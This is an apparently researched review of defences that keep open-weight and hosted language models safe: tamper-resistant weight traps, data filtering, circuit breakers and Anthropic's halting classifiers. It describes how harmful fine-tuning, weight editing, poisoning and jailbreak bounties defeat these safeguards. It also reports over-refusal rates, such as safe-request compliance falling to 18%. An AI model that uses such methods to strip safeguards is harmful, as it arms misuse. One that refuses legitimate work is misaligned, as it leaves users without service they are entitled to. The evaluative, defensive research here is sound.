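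VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success. The model's harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, an undefended Zephyr had a capability of 66.4%, so the defence had already lowered the model's score by about a third before the attack. On Qwen3, VAA ended in something like a collapse, with capability near the level of guessing. VAA is meant to anchor a model and CTRAP to destroy it, but VAA did more damage in these runs, so a defence's intended effect is a poor guide to what long fine-tuning will do.

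Zloczower and colleagues list several limits of their tests. They ran each combination only once, with one harmful dataset, and a longer attack might have overcome VAA on Zephyr. They also used their 600 capability questions to choose the settings for some defences, so those questions aren't an independent check. They didn't test SEAM, TAR or RepNoise, so the evidence against SEAM still comes mostly from Feng and colleagues.

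### Scoring the whole attack

Two models can end an attack in the same state after behaving very differently on the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single score that takes the whole attack into account. At each point t, they multiply a safety score S by a capability score C, and then add up the products over the attack:

TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and T is the length of the attack. S is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP's biosecurity test, and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divided the integral by T, which makes TRI an average over the attack.

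Suppose two models both start with S = 0.7 and C = 0.6, a product of 0.42, and fine-tuning eventually lowers S to 0.3 and the product to 0.18. If the first model's S drops after 400 of 500 steps, its score is (400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.37. If the second model's S drops after 50 steps, its score is 0.20. If they were tested only after the last step, both would score 0.18.

Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models over 500 steps of fine-tuning on four datasets. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358. The best of three defended Llama models, the one with LAT, scored 0.321, while an ordinary Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. That gap is too small to mean much, since changing one routine training setting moved the ordinary model's score by 0.022. The TAR model came last with 0.145.

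A person who guessed every answer would score about 0.19, because they would get three quarters of the biosecurity questions wrong and a quarter of the others right. TAR scored lower. Its general accuracy during the attacks averaged 14%, which suggests that it often gave no valid answer.

The ranking also depends on what you want from a defence. TRI falls when a model loses its abilities during an attack, but a self-destructive model is supposed to lose them. *TamperBench* counts such a collapse as a failed attack, whereas *TamperTest* counts it against the model. *TamperBench*'s approach makes more sense for judging whether an attacker ends up with something useful, though an honest user whose fine-tuning goes wrong might prefer *TamperTest*'s. TAR does poorly in *TamperTest* partly because collapse counts against it, although its low capability before tampering is a defect under either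 approach.

### Tampering without training

All these designs react, if at all, to the weight changes that training produces, so someone who gets harmful answers in another way may never trigger them. Wang and colleagues had already reported that SEAM gave almost no protection against direct editing of the weights.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three small open-weight models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle under tampering that needed fewer resources and no training, and the rate of harmful answers rose substantially. The paper recommends that developers test models against tampering through prompts, activations and weights before release.

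Some of these methods work better than others. The one form of tampering in *TamperBench* that left the weights unchanged had comparatively mild effects on models with seven or eight billion weights. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and a developer who has tested a trap only against fine-tuning doesn't know how the model responds to other kinds of tampering.

### The limits of slowing training down

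Experiments can't rule out a better defence that nobody has tried yet. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a general limit on defences that make harmful fine-tuning take more steps. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise.

The number of steps depends on the curvature of the loss landscape, meaning how quickly the slope changes from place to place. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss

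L = ½(Cx² + y²)

where C sets the curvature in the x direction. A step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by (1 − ηC) and y by (1 − η). If η is larger than 2/C, x overshoots by more each time and the loss grows without limit. With C = 10,000, η must therefore stay below 0.0002. But then each step reduces y by less than 0.02%, and halving y takes about 3,500 steps. One very steep direction is enough to slow down learning in every other direction.

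Rosati and colleagues used this principle to build a defence called SpecDef. It rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives practically the same answers as before but has an extremely steep landscape. The rewriting takes seconds, even for a model with 20 billion weights, and changed scores on ordinary tests by no more than about one point. At sufficient strength, it made every attempt to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on biosecurity questions break down, at all learning rates tested. Several more sophisticated training methods didn't get around it either. However, SpecDef obstructs fine-tuning on harmless data just as much as on harmful data.

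The paper then proves that an attacker who knows about the defence and has enough expertise can undo it, restoring fast training with an amount of work that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In the experiments, the attacker's work rose with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so making SpecDef a thousand times stronger adds only a fixed amount of work. A companion theorem states that, under standard assumptions about the network, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit, so the result covers a broad class of defences and not just SpecDef.

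The theorem is more relevant to anchoring than to designs that let harmful training go ahead but make the model collapse. It doesn't directly cover those designs because their protection doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a defence against determined attackers must do something other than control the speed of training. They still consider slowing it useful where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, for example to prevent accidental misuse.

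### Leaving the knowledge out

The defences described so far all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material and try to block access to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning it at all. If the knowledge was never in the weights, fine-tuning can't uncover it, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion word fragments. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, and a small classifier then determined which of those to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. Filtering with the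 classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

WMDP's biosecurity questions are known to be flawed, because someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and they scored as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

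The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million word fragments of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is what one would expect if filtering leaves knowledge out and circuit breaking only hides it. TAR and RepNoise also failed when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data.

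An outside test by Rosati and colleagues gave less favourable results. They compared ten earlier defences, including a strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, by counting the fine-tuning steps needed before the model answered more than 60% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. The table gives some of the averages at the highest learning rate they used.

| Model | Correct at the start, % | Steps to pass 60% |
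|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strict filter | 40.8 | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a higher rate. Filtering lasted longest, taking about twice as many steps to overcome as TAR, but 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000.

The two tests may not measure the same thing. The filtered model began at 41% in Rosati and colleagues' test, well above the 25% that guessing would give, although its training data was supposed to contain nothing about the subject. It may have been picking up clues from the wording of the options, and fine-tuning may have taught it to use those clues better. Or it may really learn the subject faster than O'Brien and colleagues found. Running both attacks with the cleaned-up questions would help to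 show which explanation is right. Until then, the claim that filtering resists fine-tuning better than the other methods has stronger support than the figure of 10,000 steps.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models then did well, because they could still read and reason about the text they were given. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But none of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

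This weakness matters less if an attacker can find the relevant paper with a search engine. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, the attacker could then just read the paper, so the model adds little. A model might add more by connecting many papers that a novice couldn't follow. Casper and colleagues expect a model trained in a field to be better at finding and using such material than one without that training, as human experts are, but they know of no direct test in large models.

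The researchers also trained models on deliberately false documents about biological threats. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biosecurity tests. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. They also cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Cybersecurity poses a further problem because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer has to filter before training begins, so the method can't protect a model that already exists.

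### Claimed and measured durability

Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences tested by other researchers withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because a single step usually covers several examples. The attacks in *A Few Steps Further*, for example, showed each model 27,000 examples in 3,375 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider.

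Much of the rest arises because developers usually test against a fixed set of attacks, often similar to the ones they trained against, whereas outsiders can search for any attack that works. Outsiders' conclusions can also change as they test more. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, named a method called Triplet as a leading defence. The later version's abstract doesn't mention Triplet, and according to it, current defences of this type largely fail.

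Several hundred or even several thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Both cost far less than training a model from scratch, which is the standard Henderson and colleagues originally set. An attacker also needs suitable training data, which could be the greater difficulty, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would slow anyone down.

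At least one developer of open-weight models accepts this assessment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by the Chinese company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, states that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove current safeguards, and that reviewers can easily overestimate a safeguard's durability. It ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, though an incomplete one. It also recommends releasing risky models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

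## When legitimate use sets off a trap in the weights

Most published tests of these traps measure what an attacker ends up with. But far more people fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary reasons, and a trap can hurt them by making the model worse before they change anything, as TAR did, or by ruining it when they train it on their own data, which is a false trigger. *A Few Steps Further* attacked protected models only with harmful examples, so nearly all the evidence on false triggers comes from the traps' designers.

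### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-2 model and a SEAM model on four common tasks and on exam questions from three fields. The table shows the models' percentage scores after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | SEAM model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Topics of news articles | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics | 18.8 | 17.3 |
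| General instructions | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics and logic exams | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| Medical exams | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Law and politics exams | 52.8 | 53.5 |

The SEAM model did slightly better on four of the seven and slightly worse on the other three, so none of the results looks like a false trigger. The medical result is encouraging because the questions cover clinical knowledge and anatomy. But they are multiple-choice, and learning to pick the right option is very different from learning to write about overdoses for hospital staff.

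On harmless tasks, CTRAP models scored close to ordinary models on average, though individual models varied more. After training on school mathematics, the CTRAP version of Qwen2-7B scored 3.0 points lower than the ordinary one, and the CTRAP version of Gemma2-9B scored 3.1 points higher. Yi and colleagues used only 500 examples for each task. They also plotted the collapse loss during training and report that the trap stayed inactive on harmless data. The plot is hard to interpret because they describe activation as a rise in the collapse loss, but by their formula the loss should fall as the model starts to repeat "error".

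SDD models also kept their abilities after harmless fine-tuning on chatbot conversations, and Chen and colleagues conclude that honest users will see no adverse effects. The evidence for this is limited, because they compared the fine-tuned SDD models with an ordinary model that had not had the same fine-tuning. This comparison can't show whether a protected model learns as much from an honest user's data as an unprotected one would.

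Feng and colleagues did make that comparison for Token Buncher, and found that a protected model learned a number puzzle and school mathematics about as well as an ordinary one. The trap also still worked after this harmless training. When the model later underwent harmful reinforcement learning, it gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time. Although Token Buncher works by making answers to harmful prompts very predictable, it changed the model's scores on a test of creative thinking by less than a tenth of a point.

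### Refusing safe requests

A trap can affect even users who never fine-tune the model if it makes the model too cautious. The usual test for this is XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous. For example, a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama-2 model refused 24% of the safe requests, while the SEAM model refused 16%. Both refused all the unsafe ones. This suggests that SEAM makes a model slightly less likely to refuse legitimate requests.

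Feng and colleagues found the opposite with the same test on other models. Their SEAM versions of two Qwen models complied with 56% and 60% of the safe requests, compared with 91% and 98% for the ordinary models. For Ministral-8B, compliance fell from 97% to 18%. CTRAP reduced compliance less, to between 78% and 83%, and Token Buncher kept it within about three points of the ordinary models.

Part of the difference may be that the Llama-2 model was already refusing nearly a quarter of the safe requests, which left room for improvement, whereas the Qwen and Ministral models rarely refused them. Feng and colleagues also used SEAM's default settings, which may explain some of the rest. Even so, an 18% compliance rate is low enough that a developer shouldn't assume the Llama-2 result will hold for any other model.

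### How much harmful data it takes

A company that collects customer emails or forum posts for training will probably pick up some threats, insults and dangerous advice. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by mixing harmful examples into a harmless dataset, although they meant to simulate an attacker hiding harmful data. They used the second-weakest of their five main attacks. The last row of this table repeats their result for the same attack with only harmful examples.

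| Harmful share of the data | Harmfulness, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, ordinary | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 5.5 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| 20% | 76.6 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
| 100% | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |

When 20% of the training data was harmful, the ordinary model became about as harmful as when all of it was. The SEAM model mostly kept refusing and was as capable as before the training. Wang and colleagues say the loss of capability grows with the share of harmful data, but there is hardly any loss up to 20%. The trap evidently has a threshold that this training did not reach.

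The honest company would therefore get a working model that still refuses harmful requests. But self-destruction contributed little to safety in these runs. Harmfulness most likely stayed low because parts of SEAM's training teach refusals and make harmful answers harder to learn. If those protections failed before the trap took effect, the model could become harmful without disabling itself. The SEAM model was more harmful at 20% than at 100%, and its score of 9.5 is just below the 10 that Wang and colleagues use in deciding whether a model is compromised. They report no results for shares between 20% and 100%, the range a developer would most want to know about. A more sensitive trap might prevent such failures, but it would also disable the models of more legitimate users whose data is merely untidy.

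The threshold also depends on how long the training lasts. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a SEAM model very gently on harmful data alone. Its capability fell from 45.5% at the first measurement to 25.7%, about the level of guessing, after 20 times as much training. The damage builds up, so the share of harmful data may matter less than the total amount. A million training examples that were 1% harmful would include 10,000 harmful ones, ten times as many as in SEAM's main attacks. The harmless examples might cancel out the effect of the harmful ones, since they push the weights the other way, but nobody has reported a test on that scale.

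Yi and colleagues ran a similar test of CTRAP, with film reviews as the harmless data. When 25% of the data was harmful, only 3.3% of the protected Gemma model's responses were harmful, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary model. They say mixed data activates the trap, but more gradually than purely harmful data. Their main results for these runs don't include accuracy on the film reviews, so it is unclear whether an honest user whose data was contaminated would still get a usable model.

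### Harmless data on dangerous subjects

Film reviews and news articles are easy cases because they have little in common with the harmful examples used to build a trap. Research on ordinary safety training suggests that the subject of the data matters. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that harmless data weakens a model's safeguards more when it resembles the data used in safety training. *DataShield* (2026) suggests that harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards because it makes a model more willing to comply with requests of all kinds, even though the model can still recognise harmful ones. A trap that responds to growing compliance with harmful requests could therefore be set off by someone who only wanted a more helpful assistant.

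Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests with helpful answers. Its capability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Afterwards, it still refused 98% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 8% of safe ones. However, they used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which barely sets off SEAM's trap even with harmful data. Two attacks that used it on harmful data left capability at about 48%. Full fine-tuning on the same sensitive requests would have been a harder test.

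The published tests of SEAM, CTRAP and SDD leave out several other common uses:

- *Safety research.* People fine-tune models on harmful examples to find out how dangerous they could become, or to build opponents for testing other safeguards. To the trap, this is the same as an attack.
- *Security and clinical data.* A security team may need a model that explains how real malware works, and a poison control centre needs one that discusses lethal doses. Exam questions are a poor substitute for either.
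- *Compression.* Users often store each weight with fewer digits, or delete some weights, so that a model fits on a smaller computer. The resulting changes are unlikely to line up with the direction of harmful training, so they probably wouldn't set off the trap, though they might weaken it.
- *Merging.* Hobbyists average the weights of several fine-tuned models to combine their skills. This can move a protected model in almost any direction, and the person doing it may not know what data the other models learned from.

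Legitimate use also has no neutral definition. Henderson and colleagues blocked gender identification because a government could abuse a similar classifier. An auditor checking whether a recruitment system disadvantages women might need that ability, and the trap would stop them even though it was working as designed.

### A worked example of false triggers

Most people who fine-tune models mean no harm, so even a trap that rarely goes off by mistake could affect more legitimate users than attackers.

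Suppose people start 10,000 fine-tuning projects with a protected model, and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the trap ruins every malicious project and 1% of the other 9,990. About 100 innocent projects then fail, along with 10 malicious ones. In general, the share of ruined projects that are malicious is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of all projects that are malicious, d is the share of malicious projects that the trap ruins, and f is the share of innocent projects that it ruins. Here b is 0.001, d is 1 and f is 0.01, so the answer is about 9%. If the trap caught only half the malicious projects, it would be about 5%. To make even half of the ruined projects malicious with a perfect d, the false-trigger rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

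A collapsed model is therefore weak evidence that its owner had malicious intent. The trap could still be worth having, because a missed breach does more harm than a false trigger. If those 10 projects were likely to cause serious harm and the trap really stopped them, that would justify wasting 100 training runs. But the people behind the malicious projects can try again, and the tests that defeated SDD and CTRAP suggest that some would succeed.

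Nobody knows the value of f. The harmless tests of SEAM, CTRAP and SDD described here cover about 20 combinations of model and data, and none ended in collapse. If 1% of projects set off a trap, 20 independent tests would have an 82% chance of showing no failures (0.99 to the power of 20). At a rate of 10%, the chance would be 12%. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 tests without a failure, on data as varied as what people use. Pooling three designs is crude, but it shows roughly how little the published tests can rule out.

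### Setting off somebody else's trap

A trap in the weights might also let an attacker ruin someone else's model by slipping harmful material into its training data. No published study appears to have measured this risk. The closest evidence comes from tests of SEAM on mixed data, which suggest that modest contamination in a short training run wouldn't be enough to ruin a model.

Studies of other systems show that the general worry is reasonable. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes how contaminated fine-tuning data can make a safeguard block legitimate requests. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), contaminating 0.1% of a model's original training data was enough to make it write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, but behave normally otherwise. The danger can also come from whoever publishes the model. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero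 and colleagues, 2025) showed that a released model can contain bad behaviour that appears only after users fine-tune it on their own harmless data.

Still, such sabotage seems a smaller problem than accidental triggering. The saboteur has to get contaminated examples into the victim's training data, and this ruins only the copy of the model trained on that data. The examples would presumably also have to resemble the harmful ones the trap was built to react to, so screening training data for harmful text, which careful developers do anyway, should remove many of them.

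### Recognising a false trigger

A person whose model has collapsed needs to know why. A Thales security module displays an alarm code when it halts, but a weight file has no log. Fine-tuning also often fails for ordinary reasons. For example, training steps that are too large can leave a model writing nonsense too. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a study of sabotaged training software, notes that victims easily blame a poor result on badly chosen settings or an unlucky start.

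CTRAP leaves the clearest sign, because few ordinary failures would make a model answer every question with the word "error". SEAM's strings of common words and Token Buncher's gibberish could come from many different mistakes. A partial collapse would be even harder to recognise. After the harmful-only attack in the mixed-data table, the SEAM model mostly still refused harmful requests in fluent English, but its capability had dropped by about eight points. An honest user would probably blame such a drop on poor data.

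The user could check by training an unprotected model of the same type on the same data. If only the protected one fails, the trap is the likely cause. This takes a second training run and a comparable unprotected model, and few people would think of it unless the developer had told them about the trap. Wang and colleagues' attempts at repair failed, which suggests that more training on the collapsed model wouldn't help. If so, an honest user would have to go back to the original file and work out which examples to leave out.

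## Systems that stop when an answer breaks a safety rule

A trap in the weights activates when someone retrains the model, so it doesn't stop a person who gets a harmful answer through prompting alone. Other designs respond to the answer itself. A developer can train the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to write something harmful, or run a second program that checks the text as the model writes it and cuts off harmful output.

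### Circuit breakers

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, so a prompt that gets the model past that opening can still produce the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but that the model's activations while writing it should be similar. Their method, representation rerouting, retrains the model to change those activations so that it can't use them to continue the answer. The text then becomes incoherent or stops.

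Training uses two collections of text. The first contains harmful answers that should trip the breaker. A model such as Llama 3 would refuse the matching questions, so the researchers left out many of them and kept the answers, which put the model directly into the state they wanted to disrupt. The second contains text the model should keep handling as before, including ordinary conversations, safe requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, refusals.

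Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. In slightly simplified notation, the two loss terms are

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ on other text

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, and the original model produced (1, 0) on some harmful sentence. If the new model produces (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is 0.6, and so is the loss. At (0, 1) the two are at right angles, so the loss is zero and training stops moving them apart. Without the "max", training would continue towards (−1, 0), which presumably wouldn't help, since an exact opposite carries the same information with the sign flipped. The program starts with all the weight on the rerouting term and gradually shifts weight to the other term until the two count equally.

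The 2024 results are percentages, except for the conversation score. The first row is the average across direct requests and nine kinds of attack, some of which manipulated the model's internal states.

| | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
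| Knowledge and reasoning | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Harmless chats refused | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Harmful answers became about a tenth or an eighth as common, with almost no loss of capability. However, the last row shows that the Llama model refused nearly three times as many harmless chats. On a collection of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found a much larger increase in refusals, from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues also found that the protection depended on how similar the harms in training were to those in the test. A breaker trained only on cybercrime protected less well against other harms than one trained on illegal activity in general.

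Because the breaker is part of the weights, nobody can run the model without it, but they can remove it with further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues attacked a set of models that included the released Llama model with circuit breakers, and all of them became harmful. After malicious tampering, the circuit-breaker model and three other defended models refused only about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model and 38% for TAR. Zou and colleagues had designed circuit breakers to withstand hostile prompts and manipulated activations, and hadn't tested them against retraining. A fairly short round of fine-tuning installs the breaker, so it isn't surprising that another round can remove it.

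The researchers also tried monitoring the activations without changing them. A small classifier, called a probe, checked the activations at every word fragment, and if it flagged one, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a refusal. Across five test conditions, the better of two probes cut the share of harmful requests that Llama answered from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so the real gap between the two methods may be wider.

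### Classifiers that halt a hosted model

Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on its own servers, uses classifiers of this general kind in its products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which the classifiers are separate language models. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model turns the rules into a large set of sample questions and answers, which other programs translate and rephrase for variety. One classifier learns from these samples to check the user's request, and another learns to check the answer.

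Users see a hosted model's answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each word fragment, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops sending text. It can't take back a stop, so by the later part of training the classifier's score is the highest estimate so far:

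pₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ)

In an invented example, the estimates for four successive fragments are 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. The answer stops at the third fragment, even though the fourth estimate would have been below the threshold. If the answer was harmless, training on the maximum estimate bases the penalty on the 0.70, the one estimate that would have cut the answer off for a user.

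Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly any forbidden question in a field. About 183 people made a serious attempt to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for use in a product.

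In one report that at first looked like a complete success, the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more fragments through after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, because detecting a breach is separate from acting on it.

The researchers then trained classifiers that needed less compute, using many more examples of permitted content and covering only chemical weapons. They tested them on thousands of automatically generated attacks of kinds deliberately left out of the training data. The model blocked over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

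The false-alarm rate depends on how much the rules cover. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic under the prototype's broader rules, and even the narrower version had a more noticeable effect on chemistry questions.

A public trial in February 2025 was less reassuring than the automated test. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants succeeded on at least one. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader gave participants feedback a real attacker wouldn't have, and that it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. Outside a trial, a provider can normally fix a weakness as soon as someone finds it.

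### The 2026 successor

The original system checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a single classifier that checks each answer alongside the request. This safeguard required 50% more computation, and most of their further work went into reducing the amount it needed.

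Much as in Zou and colleagues' experiment, the final design uses a probe to check the guarded model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per word fragment, while a separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion. The probe can therefore check all traffic. It passes only about 5.5% to a slower classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate more false alarms from the probe.

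Training averages the probe's raw scores over 16 fragments to keep its output from jumping too much. Raw scores above zero point towards harm. If one fragment scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each, the average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The fragment that scored 8 would have given more than 99.9% on its own.

The table compares four stages of the work. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

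| System | Computing cost, % of the original design's | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The cost saving is the firmest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system costs roughly 1% as much to run as a large Claude model. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in the background on a month of real traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the rebuilt original in the table refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably comes from different thresholds and training rather than the new architecture.

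The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If vulnerabilities turned up at the same rate as in the original design, the expected number in that many attempts would be 3.7, but the chance of finding at most one would still be about 12%. At the rate for the two classifiers in sequence, that chance would be nearly 50%. The final system may be the most robust of the four, but a single discovery isn't enough to establish that. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

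They give no overall share of attacks blocked to compare directly with the earlier 95%. In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human testers, roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and adding a classifier lowered that further. Stored attacks are an easier test because nobody had adapted them to the new system.

### Why the provider has to run it

A halting classifier works because the user has no direct access to the model. The provider's server generates the text, checks it and sends it if it passes, so a user can get past the check only by causing the classifier to misclassify the text.

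With an open-weight model, the user runs the whole system and can leave the classifier out, as with Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Casper and colleagues exclude output filters from their list of open-weight safeguards for this reason. The user can also leave out a probe, because it uses the model's activations but the model doesn't need it to generate text.

The strong results for Anthropic's classifiers are therefore very little evidence of what would protect a downloaded model. The classifiers' protection also depends on the provider keeping the model's weights secret, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

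### Failing closed and failing open

A safeguard *fails closed* if the service stops when a classifier is uncertain about a request or a server breaks down, and *fails open* if the service carries on.

Suppose the classifier's servers are down for 0.1% of the year, about nine hours. If the system fails closed, everybody loses the service during that time, including people in the middle of urgent work. If it fails open, the model keeps answering without the classifier, and most people notice nothing. This can do more harm than the short duration suggests, because an attacker who can detect or cause the outage will concentrate on those hours.

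Gaps can also last much longer, because a system that fails open looks as if it is working. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged conversations.

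When Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards, a model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing, which left 62 from neither source. The harm seems to have been small, but that was partly luck. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of the vendors. If the platforms had failed closed, the contractors' work would have stopped on the first day and somebody would have fixed the setting.

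Failing closed can block harmless requests even when nothing is broken, because the provider has to decide how to treat doubtful ones. In a post on redeploying Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That figure clearly reflects much greater caution than 0.05% of requests, though the two aren't directly comparable, since one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

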